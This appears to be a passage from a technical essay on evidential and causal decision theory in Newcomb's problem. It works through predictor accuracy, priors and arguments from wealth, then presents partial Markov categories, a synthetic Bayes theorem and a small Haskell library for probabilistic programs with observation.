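The validity is again 0.25, and dividing by it gives one-boxing a 0.8 probability of $10 and a 0.2 probability of nothing, an average of $8. If line 6 observes "two", the program returns 0.05 (11) + 0.20 (1), and the average after the same division is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = $3. One-boxing is still better, but its average is now only $5 higher, down from $9.

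To find the accuracy at which the lead disappears, let r be the probability of a correct prediction, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing is worth 10r. Two-boxing is worth 1 + 10(1 − r), because the agent always gets the $1 and finds the $10 only when the predictor is wrong. The two are equal when 20r = 11, so the break-even accuracy is 0.55. For a small prize x and a large prize z, the same calculation gives

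r = 1/2 + x / 2z,

which is 0.5005 for $1,000 and $1,000,000. With these prizes, a predictor only slightly better than a coin is enough for EDT to recommend one box.

Nozick thought people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy were 0.6. Under EDT, however, one-boxing is worth $600,000 at that accuracy and two-boxing $401,000. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) disagrees with Nozick and thinks many people would take one box at 0.6.

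A predictor can also be better at predicting one choice than the other. Let p₁ be the probability that the opaque box is full given that the agent takes one box, and p₂ the probability that it is full given that she takes both. One-boxing is worth z × p₁ and two-boxing is worth z × p₂ + x, so EDT recommends one box exactly when

p₁ − p₂ > x / z.

Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky offered 40 people a box with 20 points and another that might hold 250. They told the participants that a computer program had predicted their choices, though no such program existed. They also said that 92% of earlier participants who took only the second box had found the 250 points in it, against 17% of those who took both. The difference between these rates is 0.75, well above the threshold of 20/250 = 0.08, so one-boxing had the higher expected score, 230 points against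 62.5 for two-boxing, and 65% of the participants chose it.

### The prior on the prediction

In the student's program, changing the action prior made no difference to the value of studying. The same is true of line 2 here, but not of line 1. Di Lavore and colleagues do not vary the prior on the prediction. Suppose that line 1 gives "one" a probability of 0.99 and that every other line stays the same. After line 4, the subdistribution is

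0.396 (one, one) + 0.099 (one, two) + 0.001 (two, one) + 0.004 (two, two).

The opaque box is full with probability 0.396 / 0.397 = 0.9975 given one-boxing, so the expected value of one-boxing is about $9.97. The probability is 0.099 / 0.103 = 0.9612 given two-boxing, so the expected value of two-boxing is about $1 + $9.61 = $10.61. EDT now recommends taking both boxes.

The results are quick to check using odds. A run is four times as likely to survive line 4 if the prediction matches the choice. One-boxing therefore multiplies the prior odds of a full box by four, and two-boxing divides them by four. Prior odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1 with one-boxing and 1 to 4 with two-boxing, which correspond to the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in the original program. Prior odds of 99 to 1 become 396 to 1 and 24.75 to 1, so the box is very probably full in either case.

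Both programs seem to describe a predictor that is right 80% of the time. In one sense they do, since the matching runs make up 0.400 / 0.500 = 80% of the runs that survive line 4 in the second program too. But the accuracy for each choice is very different:

| | Even prior | 0.99 on "one" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all runs | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the prediction is "one" | 80% | 80% |
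| Accuracy when the prediction is "two" | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy for one-boxers | 80% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy for two-boxers | 80% | 3.9% |
| Value of one box | $8 | $9.97 |
| Value of two boxes | $3 | $10.61 |

EDT uses only the predictor's accuracy for each choice, and the constraint in line 4 sets both accuracies to 80% only if the prior over predictions is even. With prizes of $1 and $10, EDT's recommendation changes once the prior on either prediction exceeds about 0.97. With the usual prizes, the prior has to exceed about 0.9997, because the threshold for p₁ − p₂ is then only 0.001. With a perfect predictor, the prior makes no difference as long as both predictions have nonzero probability, because the constraint removes every run in which the prediction and the choice differ.

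People outside programming have also confused overall accuracy with accuracy for each choice. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first saw no puzzle in a predictor that was right 90% of the time, since surely about 90% of people would take both boxes and the predictor could always predict that. Such a predictor would be right 90% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. The opaque box would always be empty, so EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both boxes. Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that Newcomb's problem is indeterminate if only the overall accuracy is given. Neal stipulates that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, which is what most authors seem to intend.

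### The predictor as a channel

One way to write this stipulation into a program is to draw the prediction from the choice:

```
choice ← UNIFORM{one, two}
prediction ← CASE choice OF
    one ↦ 0.8 one + 0.2 two
    two ↦ 0.2 one + 0.8 two
```

The predictor is now a channel, a function that maps each input to a distribution over outputs. The program needs neither a constraint nor a separate prior on the prediction. One-boxing is worth $8 and two-boxing $3, and these values stay the same if the first line gives "one" a probability of 0.99. The (prediction, choice) pairs then have weights of 0.792 for (one, one), 0.198 for (two, one), 0.002 for (one, two) and 0.008 for (two, two). The expected value of two-boxing is still (0.002 × 11 + 0.008 × 1) / 0.010 = $3.

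This program gives EDT the right probabilities, but it is a poor causal model. Its second line makes the prediction depend on the choice, although the predictor acted first. For this reason, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) leaves out any effect of the act on the prediction. Intervening on the choice in this program would change the prediction, so CDT would recommend taking one box.

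A more faithful program draws the prediction and the choice from a common cause:

```
disposition ← UNIFORM{one, two}
choice ← CASE disposition OF
    one ↦ 0.9 one + 0.1 two
    two ↦ 0.1 one + 0.9 two
prediction ← CASE disposition OF
    one ↦ 0.875 one + 0.125 two
    two ↦ 0.125 one + 0.875 two
```

If an agent takes one box, the probability that it has the one-boxing disposition is 0.9, so the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. By symmetry, the predictor's accuracy for two-boxers is also 0.8, and the values of one-boxing and two-boxing are again $8 and $3. Setting the choice from outside now leaves the prediction at even odds, as it should in Newcomb's problem.

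But this program is also sensitive to its prior. If 99% of agents are disposed to take one box, the expected value is $8.74 for one-boxing and $9.13 for two-boxing, although the predictor's overall accuracy is still 80%. Most of the two-boxers are then agents who acted against a one-boxing disposition, and the predictor usually expected them to take one box. The problem disappears if agents always follow their dispositions and the predictor reads each disposition correctly with probability 0.8. The values are then $8 and $3 for any prior that includes both dispositions, because the choice completely reveals the disposition.

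The constraint program with a lopsided prior exactly describes a different situation, which Neal calls an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, according to what the majority of people would do. Participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. A participant who sees herself as typical, and thinks either majority equally likely, should assign probability 0.8 to her own choice matching the majority's. If she was already 99% sure that most people take one box, she learns little about the majority from her own choice, and with prizes of $1 and $10 her expected payoffs are the $9.97 and $10.61 found above. Line 1 then represents her opinion about the majority, and the constraint in line 4 makes her choice agree with that majority 80% of the time.

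### When the conditional probabilities are justified

All of these programs assume some level of accuracy for the predictor. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. José Luis Bermúdez challenged its supporters to describe a case in full and explain how a rational agent could arrive at the required probabilities. In August 2026, Neal took up this challenge with a predictor that needs only ordinary statistics.

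This predictor sorts people into categories by attributes such as education, height or brain volume, and estimates what share of each category takes one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to one in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in a person's category, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it has to randomise, predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and, with probability 0.139, for each person in the larger one. Its accuracy is then 77.0% for both choices.

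Getting the estimates would take some deceit. What people say they would do with imaginary boxes may differ from what they would do with real money, so the predictor first has to convince a sample of people that it already predicts well, then observe their choices. It may need to repeat this, advertising a lower accuracy each time, until it can achieve the accuracy it advertises. Neal admits that nobody is likely to run such a scheme, but points out that the obstacles are practical.

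An accurate predictor is not enough, however. EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, which depend on everything else she knows. Neal therefore adds a second condition. Given either choice, and all of her private knowledge, the agent must still believe that the prediction is correct with the advertised probability. Whether she should believe this depends on what she knows about the method:

- If she knows her category and how often the predictor predicts one-boxing for it, she knows the probability of a full box before she chooses. Her choice tells her nothing more, so EDT recommends both boxes. A philosophy student is in this position if she knows that the predictor asked only about her studies and that philosophy students nearly always take both.
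- If she does not know her category, the condition holds exactly, even if she knows every other detail of the method. Her choice is evidence about which category she belongs to.
- If she knows her category but not how its members usually choose, her own choice is evidence about theirs. The condition holds exactly if nothing she knows distinguishes one category from another, and approximately in many other cases.

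In one of Neal's simulations of this last situation, the predictor correctly predicts 70% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, the categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, and the agent belongs to the smaller. She expects people in both categories, especially the larger, to tend to take two boxes. She should then assign a probability of 0.769 to the prediction being correct if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. The probability of a full box is 0.769 in the first case and 1 − 0.287 = 0.713 in the second, a difference of 0.056. This is above the threshold of 0.001 for the usual prizes but below the threshold of 0.1 for prizes of $1 and $10, so an evidential decision theorist would take one box in the first game and both in the second.

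Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat to the condition. An agent may know that she has read Nozick, has a headache, or has just thought of an unusually clever argument for two boxes, and so doubt that the figures for her category apply to her. In another simulation, where the predictor is 70% accurate, someone with a trait that a fifth of people share should put the chance of a correct prediction at about 0.56, against about 0.73 for everyone else. The predictor can reduce such doubts by not revealing its categories. Neal persuasively answers the charge that the problem is impossible, but the argument also shows that the program should use the agent's own probability, which may differ from the predictor's record.

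### The dominance argument

The argument for two boxes starts from the payoff table. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $11 rather than $10. If it is empty, taking both yields $1 rather than nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1 either way, and the agent cannot affect whether the opaque box is full. CDT therefore uses the same probability p of a full box for both actions, so one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 10p + 1. The $1 difference does not depend on the predictor's accuracy.

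Nozick illustrated the argument by having the agent imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box from the back. The friend may not speak, but the agent knows that, whatever is in the box, the friend hopes she will take both boxes. It seems perverse to ignore the wishes of someone who wants the same thing and knows more.

The student who didn't study for her exam also used the same p in both rows, and she was wrong to do so. A friend who knew that she would pass, or that she would fail, could also tell her that studying would only lower her payoff by 2. So the fact that one would choose the same action after learning either answer is not enough to justify that action. The causal decision theorist has to add that studying affects the exam result, while taking the second box does not affect the contents of the first. Evidential decision theorists accept this difference but deny that it matters,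 because the columns still depend probabilistically on the rows.

As Neal reports, Ahmed answers this kind of argument by saying that the agent faces a different problem once she has the information. Her choice is a symptom of what is in the box only until she looks, so she can consistently take one box now even if she would take both once she knew. Neal finds this unconvincing, arguing that some common cause, perhaps upbringing, religion or genes, must link the choice with the prediction, and that an agent who knew exactly how it worked should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible common cause, Neal argues, it also holds for an agent who doesn't know which one is at work. Ahmed would object to this last step for the same reason as before, so the exchange does not settle the matter. Neal's verdict applies only to predictors that rely on statistics. If the predictor simulates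 the agent's thoughts, Neal holds that CDT can also recommend taking one box, because the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers reply that they end up with more money. With the 80% predictor and the small prizes, they average $8 and two-boxers average $3. They argue that if two-boxing were rational, two-boxers would end up richer.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells considers two ways to turn this taunt into an argument. The simpler one is that one-boxing has the higher expected return and rational agents maximise expected return. But expected return in this sense is just conditional expected utility, so the argument assumes EDT in order to prove it. The better version is an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem get richer than people who follow CDT, supposedly because EDT gives better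 advice.

Wells replies with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes and the options are the same, but an observer fills the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers end up far richer because their eyes give them the opportunity to win $1,000,000, even though their choice loses them $1,000. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, it rewards people for a feature of their brains, and comparing incomes tests the quality of decisions only if everyone had an equal opportunity.

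An evidential decision theorist can point out that EDT recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, since the agent knows her own eye colour and so learns nothing about the box from her choice. Wells agrees. But in Newcomb's problem, she learns which opportunity she had only by choosing. This explains why EDT treats the two cases differently, but it does not answer the objection to the argument from wealth, which was supposed to show that the one-boxers' money comes from good decisions. Bluecomb offers another explanation that fits the facts equally well.

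Neal's impersonal problem gives one-boxers and two-boxers the same opportunity, because the opaque box is either full for everyone or empty for everyone. Two-boxers therefore always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers who faced the same predictor, so the taunt does not apply. EDT still recommends one box whenever the accuracy exceeds the break-even figure, because an agent with no other information takes her own choice as evidence of what the majority does.

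Wells also constructs a problem in which the argument from wealth counts against EDT. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor then guesses whether she will pay. It turns a light on if the box contains the cheque and it predicted she would take the box for free, and leaves the light off if the box contains the invoice and it predicted she would pay. In the other two cases, it tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the light on. Before choosing, the agent must either look at the light or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

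Suppose that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, paying for the box is a sure sign that it contains the cheque, so she gains $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and is worth 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000, or about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. Under EDT, she therefore pays the $3,000 whether the light is on or off, although this has no effect on what is in the box. If she foresees this, she expects to lose $2,000 by looking at the light. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid seeing it, because she will then take the box for free, which is worth $1,000, and expects to lose only $1,000 overall. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

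A fair coin determines what is in the box before the predictor acts, so everyone has the same opportunity, and Wells concludes that this version of the argument is sound. It challenges EDT more strongly than the original argument challenges CDT. But the loss depends on the agent choosing again after she sees the light. Before she sees it, she would rather take the box for free whatever the light shows, and an evidential decision theorist who could commit to that plan would do as well as a causal decision theorist.

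Sjölander asks which theory a policymaker should teach a population to make it richer. The answer depends on how much the teaching affects the prediction. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor predicts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT rather than EDT. If agents apply their theories correctly, those who follow CDT gain the small prize x, but their probability of winning the large prize z is lower by Δ, so CDT does better when Δ is less than x/z. For prizes of $1 and $10, the threshold is 0.1. A predictor that uses only age, sex and education would make the same predictions under either theory, so Δ would be zero and teaching CDT would add $1 per person. If the predictor also uses signs of how people reason, and is right 80% of the time under either theory, Δ is 0.6 and teaching EDT adds an average of $5 per person.

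This makes the argument from wealth precise, but it evaluates a change made before the prediction. A causal decision theorist can agree that becoming a one-boxer before the brain scan would be profitable, and still say that someone whose box is already full or empty should take both boxes.

### Newcomb University

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a one-act play, presents both theories as their critics see them. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, keeps putting a finger into electrical outlets and getting shocks. The outlets scan the brains of people who approach and predict whether they will touch. If an outlet predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives a slightly worse shock to anyone who does not. If it predicts no touch, it shocks no one and plays a pleasant melody when touched. Touching is therefore better whatever the outlet has predicted. Causey has never heard the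 melody, while the freshmen and passers-by who leave the outlets alone never get shocks.

Professor Evidentia follows EDT and wants to spare a visitor pain. A week ago, a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire a stun gun at the visitor today. It gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia would not fire, and none otherwise. Evidentia prepares to fire, because firing adds one shock but is evidence that the visitor received none last week, while refraining is evidence that she received twenty. The visitor remembers what happened and offers to tell her, but Evidentia refuses to listen, because either answer would persuade her not to fire. She reasons that the device would then probably have predicted this and given the twenty shocks.

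The visitor concludes that both professors are irrational, but the professors reply that their situations are the same in every relevant respect. Touching the outlet and sparing the visitor both correspond to taking two boxes. Each is the better choice whatever the prediction was, but is also a sign of a bad prediction. Anyone who condemns Causey should therefore approve of Evidentia, and vice versa. Almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both are irrational.

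Causal decision theorists can defend Causey by arguing that every available outcome involved a shock and that Causey chose the milder one. Evidential decision theorists can defend Evidentia by arguing that the audience, like the visitor, knows about last week, whereas Evidentia has to act without that knowledge. They can also argue that Evidentia would notice in herself whatever the device detected, in which case, under EDT, she should not fire.

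Elga agrees with the professors that the two cases are equivalent and suspects that their details mislead us. An audience may not fully believe in the strange devices, and may half suppose that the outlets are ordinary and the predictor is a smoke detector. If the professors took that possibility seriously enough, then under either theory, both of them should stop. Elga concludes that a defence of either theory needs both an attractive argument for its answer to Newcomb's problem and an explanation of why the opposite answer is so tempting.

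## Partial Markov categories as an algebra of observation

The programs in the previous sections draw random values, discard some runs and normalise the rest. Di Lavore and Román looked for the least mathematical structure needed to write such programs and solve them by EDT, and arrived at the partial Markov category, an algebra of random processes that may fail. In this algebra, a single formula expresses EDT, and Bayes' theorem follows from a few rules for copying and comparing values.

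### Boxes and wires

A category is a collection of processes together with a way to chain them, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. In the categories that matter here, processes can also run side by side. A string diagram shows each process as a box and each value that passes between processes as a wire. The problem of the student who is deciding whether to study has this diagram, which runs from left to right:

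```
          ┌──[exam]──┐
[prior]───●          [utility]───
          └──────────┘
```

The box "prior" draws an action, and the dot copies it. One copy goes to the exam, which produces a pass or a fail, and the other goes straight to the box that computes the utility.

Write f(y | x) for the probability that a process f outputs y when its input is x. To evaluate a diagram, multiply the values of all its boxes and sum over every wire that is neither an input nor an output of the whole. The probability that the student ends up with utility u is therefore

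P(u) = Σ prior(a) × exam(r | a) × utility(u | a, r),

where the sum runs over the actions a and the results r. Only studying and passing gives a utility of 8, so P(8) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

### Copying, discarding and comparing

Besides the boxes, a diagram can contain three standard operations on wires:

- Copy turns a value x into the pair (x, x).
- Discard ends a wire and throws its value away.
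- Compare takes two values, passes one of them on if they are equal, and fails otherwise.

The statement OBSERVE(action = study) compares the action with the constant "study".

Copying the output of a process can differ from running the process twice. Tossing a fair coin once and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, with probability 0.5 each, while two tosses give four combinations with probability 0.25 each. A process is deterministic if copying its output is the same as running it twice on the same input. A process is total if running it and discarding its output is the same as never running it. A coin toss is total, but an observation is not, because it removes runs even if nothing later uses its output.

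| | Every process is total | Processes may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every process is deterministic | Functions | Partial functions, such as division, which is undefined at zero |
| Processes may be random | Markov categories | Partial Markov categories |

Tobias Fritz named Markov categories in 2020, building on work by Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs. Robin Cockett and Stephen Lack developed a similar algebra for partial functions. Di Lavore and Román combine the two.

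Compare satisfies two rules. The first is that copying a value and then comparing the copies leaves the value unchanged. The second, called the Frobenius rule, is that comparing two values and then copying the result is the same as copying one value first and comparing one of its copies with the other value. In a program, the Frobenius rule means that observing a variable before copying it has the same effect as observing it afterward.

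### Why a Markov category cannot express an observation

A test for equality has two inputs and no output, since all that matters is whether it passes. In a Markov category every process is total, which means that running it and discarding its output is the same as discarding its inputs. Because the test has no output to discard, running it is the same as discarding its inputs, so it passes whatever they are. Di Lavore and Román give this as their reason for moving beyond Markov categories.

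A process without an output produces a distribution over a set with only one element, which must have probability 1. If a programmer used such a process to require that the prediction in Newcomb's problem match the choice, it would not rule out any of the four combinations of prediction and choice. The test can exclude the mismatched combinations only if the total probability may fall below 1.

### The subdistribution monad

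A subdistribution over a set X amounts to an ordinary distribution over X ∪ {⊥}, where the extra element ⊥ stands for failure and has the missing probability. Only finitely many elements may have positive probability. After the student's program observes that she studies, the subdistribution is 0.40 (pass) + 0.10 (fail), and ⊥ has probability 0.50.

To chain processes that output subdistributions, one needs a way to treat a plain value as a subdistribution and a way to flatten a subdistribution over subdistributions into a single one. A monad is a structure that supplies both. Here a plain value x becomes the subdistribution with weight 1 on x, and flattening multiplies the weights and adds them up. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of the subdistribution 0.8 (pass) + 0.2 (fail) and a 0.5 chance of 0.3 (pass), which has lost the other 0.7. Flattening gives 0.55 (pass) + 0.10 (fail), with a total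 of 0.65. The rule for running f and then g is

(f ; g)(z | x) = Σ f(y | x) × g(z | y),

where the sum runs over the intermediate values y. Runs that fail in f contribute nothing to this sum, so they never reach g.

Di Lavore and Román prove that, under some technical conditions, adding a failure outcome to any Markov category produces a partial Markov category. Examples include finite subdistributions and subdistributions over the real numbers.

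*Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) contrasts its approach with "black-hole semantics", in which any chance of failure counts as certain failure, and which Shah Mohammed has studied in detail. Conditioning requires the runs that pass the observation to keep their weights, but under black-hole semantics the student's program would never return anything, because half of its runs fail.

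### Conditionals and normalisation

A partial Markov category is a category with copy and discard in which every process with two outputs splits into a marginal and a conditional. If f turns an input x into a pair (y, z), the marginal m and the conditional c are

m(y | x) = Σ f(y, z | x), summing over z,

c(z | x, y) = f(y, z | x) / m(y | x),

and multiplying them gives f back. Where m(y | x) is zero, Di Lavore and Román let the conditional fail, which does no harm because that y never occurs. If the category also has compare, they call it discrete. Programs with OBSERVE need a discrete one.

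The requirement that the two parts multiply to f does not yet determine them when processes can fail. Take the student's subdistribution 0.40 (study, pass) + 0.10 (study, fail). The natural split has the marginal 0.5 (study) and the conditional 0.8 (pass) + 0.2 (fail). But the marginal 1 (study) and the conditional 0.4 (pass) + 0.1 (fail) have the same product. To exclude splits like this, the 2023 definition requires conditionals to be quasi-total, which means that for each input their total weight is either 1 or 0:

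Σ c(z | x, y) = 1 or 0, summing over z.

In 2025, Di Lavore and colleagues dropped quasi-totality from the definition. They instead require the marginal to be f with the other output discarded. In the example, this marginal is 0.5 (study). The conditional must then have a total weight of 1 wherever the marginal is positive, so the rest of the theory hardly changes.

Normalisation needs no new operation. The validity of f and its normalisation n(f) are

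v(x) = Σ f(y | x) = 1 − f(⊥ | x),

n(f)(y | x) = f(y | x) / v(x),

with n(f) undetermined where v(x) is zero. This is the split into marginal and conditional again. One can always give f an additional output that carries no information. The marginal on that empty output is the validity, and the conditional is the normalisation. The 2023 paper at one point calls v(x) the probability of failure, but its formula gives the probability of success.

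### Bayes' theorem in diagrams

Let p be a prior distribution over X and f a channel from X to Y. The Bayesian inversion of f is the channel in the opposite direction,

f†(x | y) = p(x) × f(y | x) / Σ p(x′) × f(y | x′),

where the sum runs over all x′ in X. It is another conditional, namely that of x given y in their joint distribution.

Now consider a program that draws x from p, draws y′ from f, observes that y′ equals a constant y, and returns x. Di Lavore and Román's "synthetic" Bayes theorem states that this program is the same as applying f† to y, apart from a numerical factor. They prove it in three steps, using only the rules for diagrams:

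1. One can produce the pair (x, y′) in either order, by drawing x from p and then y′ from f, or by drawing y′ from its overall distribution and then x from f†. Replace the first method with the second.
2. The diagram now copies y′, sends one copy to f† and compares the other with y. By the Frobenius rule, one can do the comparison before the copying.
3. Only y can pass the comparison. Since y is a constant, one can copy it, feed one copy to f† and leave the other in the comparison. No wire now connects the comparison to the rest of the diagram, so it contributes only a number.

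That number is the validity, Σ p(x′) × f(y | x′).

*Partial Markov Categories* applies this algebra to the Three Prisoners problem. A governor pardons one of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, at random and tells only the warden. A asks the warden to name one of the others who will be executed. The warden does not lie, and would choose at random if both B and C were going to die. The warden names B. The probability of this answer is 1/2 if A has the pardon, 0 if B has it and 1 if C has it. Observing the answer leaves the subdistribution 1/6 (A) + 1/3 (C), with a validity of 1/2. The Bayesian inversion gives 1/3 for A and 2/3 for C directly, and multiplying these by the validity gives the same subdistribution. A's chance of having the pardon is still 1/3, not the 1/2 he might expect, while C's has doubled. The arithmetic is the same as in the Monty Hall problem.

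For finite sets, the theorem gives only the ordinary formula. But its proof uses no sums or fractions, so the theorem holds in any category with the same operations. In the category of sets and relations, for example, processes specify which outputs are possible but not how probable they are, and an observation only rules out possibilities.

### EDT as a formula

Di Lavore and Román build a decision problem from three processes. The environment w produces a state c and an observation o. The agent a receives o and produces an action. The process f computes the utility from the state and the action. It may also fail, which lets it impose constraints such as requiring the prediction to match the choice.

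```
      ┌── c ───────────────┐
[w]───┤                    [f]─── utility
      └── o ──[a]──●───────┘
                   │
              compare with x
```

To evaluate an action x, copy the agent's action and compare one copy with x. The result is a subdistribution over utilities,

s(u) = Σ w(c, o) × a(x | o) × f(u | c, x),

where the sum runs over the states c and the observations o. Normalising it and taking the mean gives

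V(x) = Σ u × s(u) / Σ s(u),

where both sums run over the utilities u. EDT recommends the action x with the highest V(x).

The action prior did not matter in the student's problem because she observes nothing before she chooses, so a(x | o) is the same in every term of the formula and cancels when we divide by the validity. If the agent's choice depends on what it sees, a(x | o) does not cancel. It gives more weight to the observations after which the agent is likely to choose x, so the action becomes evidence about what the agent saw. The definition also selects one action x overall, without holding o fixed, which is how Di Lavore and Román conclude that EDT takes one box even if both boxes are transparent.

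EDT only compares the action with a constant, which simplifies the calculation. In Newcomb's problem, the constraint compares two variables, the prediction and the choice. Once the choice is fixed at x, it is enough to compare the prediction with x, and one can use Bayes' theorem to replace that comparison with a conditional. Di Lavore and Román therefore need the compare operation to write down a decision problem but not to solve it.

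A partial Markov category gives a normalised result for each action, but its algebra does not include taking the mean utility of each action or choosing the action with the highest mean. Ranking the results this way requires numerical probabilities and utilities. In the category of relations, one could find out which utilities are possible given each action, but EDT could not calculate their mean without probabilities.

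### The Haskell library

Di Lavore and Román's Haskell code does these calculations with a library of a few dozen lines. The library stores a distribution as a function from values to exact fractions. The table lists its main functions and their results for the student.

| Function | What it computes | For the student |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | Weight 1 on a given value and 0 on all others | – |
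| `observe` | Weight 1 if a condition is true and 0 if it is false | Leaves 0.40 (8) + 0.10 (−2) if she studies |
| `total` | The sum of all weights, which is the validity | 0.5 |
| `normalize` | Each weight divided by the total | 0.8 (8) + 0.2 (−2) |
| `expectedValue` | The mean value after normalisation | 6 |
| `argmax` | The action for which the program has the highest expected value | "study", since 6 is greater than 3 |

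The operator `>>=` joins one line of a program to the next by applying the chaining formula given earlier, which multiplies weights and sums over every intermediate value. If the condition in `observe` is false, everything after it has weight zero, and the library does nothing else to discard the run.

The library is deterministic. When a program "draws" an action, the library goes through every possible action and keeps track of the weights. The answers are therefore exact, but every variable must have finitely many values, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty variables with two values each have more than a million combinations. This is fine for the puzzles in the paper, which need only a few variables.

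`argmax` needs normalised means to compare actions that have different priors, so the comment in the code that describes normalisation as mere pretty printing is wrong in general. The error is harmless in the paper's two sample programs, because they give every candidate the same prior and all the validities are equal.

### Proving that two programs are equal

In their 2024 paper, Di Lavore and colleagues also give rules for rewriting programs in the OBSERVE notation. The rules allow swapping two neighbouring statements if neither uses a variable the other produces, and writing the two sides of an observation in either order. They also allow replacing x with y in the rest of the program after OBSERVE(x = y), and deleting OBSERVE(x = x).

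They prove that these rules are sound and complete for copy-discard-compare categories, which are the categories with the three operations on wires. Soundness means that if the rules turn one program into another, the two are equal in every such category. Completeness is the converse, that the rules can turn one program into another whenever the two are equal in every such category. The proof uses a category whose processes are the programs themselves. Two programs are equal in that category only if the rules can turn one into the other, so any equation that holds in every copy-discard-compare category follows from the rules.

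The rules are not complete for subdistributions alone. Tossing a fair coin and then turning it over gives the same distribution as just tossing it, but this equality does not follow from the rules because they do not use the probabilities inside a draw. Di Lavore and colleagues point out that one could add rules for weighted averages, but that this would exclude many other models, including those for continuous probability.

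In the program for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the first line draws the prediction and the second draws the choice. Neither line uses the other's result, so the rule for swapping statements allows them to be exchanged, and the result counts as the same program. The order of the lines therefore does not represent the fact that the predictor acted first. EDT does not use this fact, but the causal decision theorist's argument depends on it.

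As a formula, the paper's result that one may normalise after every line is

n(f ; g) = n(n(f) ; g).

For a given input x, normalising f divides everything by the single number v(x), and the final normalisation cancels that number. Replacing g with n(g) as well is invalid, and was the mistake in the Monty Hall calculation. According to *Partial Markov Categories*, probabilistic programming languages implicitly rely on the formula when they renormalise in the middle of a run.

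### Uncertain evidence

OBSERVE requires the agent to be certain of what it observed. There are two well-known rules for evidence that is less than certain, one due to Judea Pearl and the other to Richard Jeffrey, whose theory of desirability appeared earlier. Both start from a prior p over X and a channel f from X to Y, and update the prior on uncertain evidence about Y. In Pearl's rule, the evidence is a weight q(y) between 0 and 1 for each y, and the new probability of x is proportional to

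p(x) × Σ f(y | x) × q(y).

In Jeffrey's rule, the evidence is a new distribution t over Y, and the new probability of x is

Σ t(y) × f†(x | y).

Suppose an examiner assigns probability 0.02 to a student having seen the exam paper in advance. The chance of full marks is 0.9 for someone who has seen the paper and 0.1 for anyone else. The examiner glimpses the student's result from across the room and is "80% sure" that it shows full marks.

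| | Pearl | Jeffrey |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for full marks and for less | q = 0.8 and 0.2 | t = 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Calculation | 0.02 × 0.74 = 0.0148 for having seen the paper, 0.98 × 0.26 = 0.2548 against | 0.8 × 0.155 + 0.2 × 0.002 |
| New probability that the student saw the paper | 0.055 | 0.125 |
| New probability of full marks | 0.34 | 0.80 |

The answers differ because "80% sure" means something different in each rule. In Pearl's rule, it means that the glimpse is four times as likely if the student has full marks as if they don't. Full marks had a prior probability of only 0.116, so they are still less likely than not after the glimpse. In Jeffrey's rule, 0.8 is the examiner's final probability of full marks, with the prior already taken into account. To get from 0.116 to 0.8, the examiner would need a glimpse about 30 times as likely under full marks as under anything less. Pearl's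 rule also gives 0.125 with this ratio. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the examiner is describing the strength of the glimpse or their final opinion.

The rules also differ in how they combine multiple pieces of evidence. Pearl's rule multiplies weights, so the order of the evidence does not matter. Under Jeffrey's rule, a second set of probabilities for the same result replaces the first.

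Di Lavore and colleagues write both rules as diagrams and prove that they coincide when the evidence is a single certain value. EDT treats the agent's action as certain evidence, so both rules lead to the same recommendation. The choice of rule can still matter when describing the problem. For example, the noisy test for an imperfect predictor in Newcomb's problem is a Pearl update, because it multiplies the weight of each combination by 0.8 or 0.2. It produces an overall accuracy of 80% only because a match and a mismatch were equally likely before the test.

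### Continuous variables

Comparison fails for quantities that can take any real value. Suppose the temperature of a room has a normal distribution with mean 20 and variance 4, and a thermometer adds an independent error with mean 0 and variance 1. The thermometer reads 23. Every exact reading has probability zero, so OBSERVE(reading = 23) discards all the runs and leaves nothing to normalise.

Yet the question of how warm the room is has a standard answer. The covariance between temperature and reading is 4, and the variance of the reading is 5. Given the reading, the temperature has a normal distribution with

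mean 20 + (4 / 5) × (23 − 20) = 22.4

variance 4 − 4² / 5 = 0.8.

The conditional exists, and only the route through a validity of zero fails.

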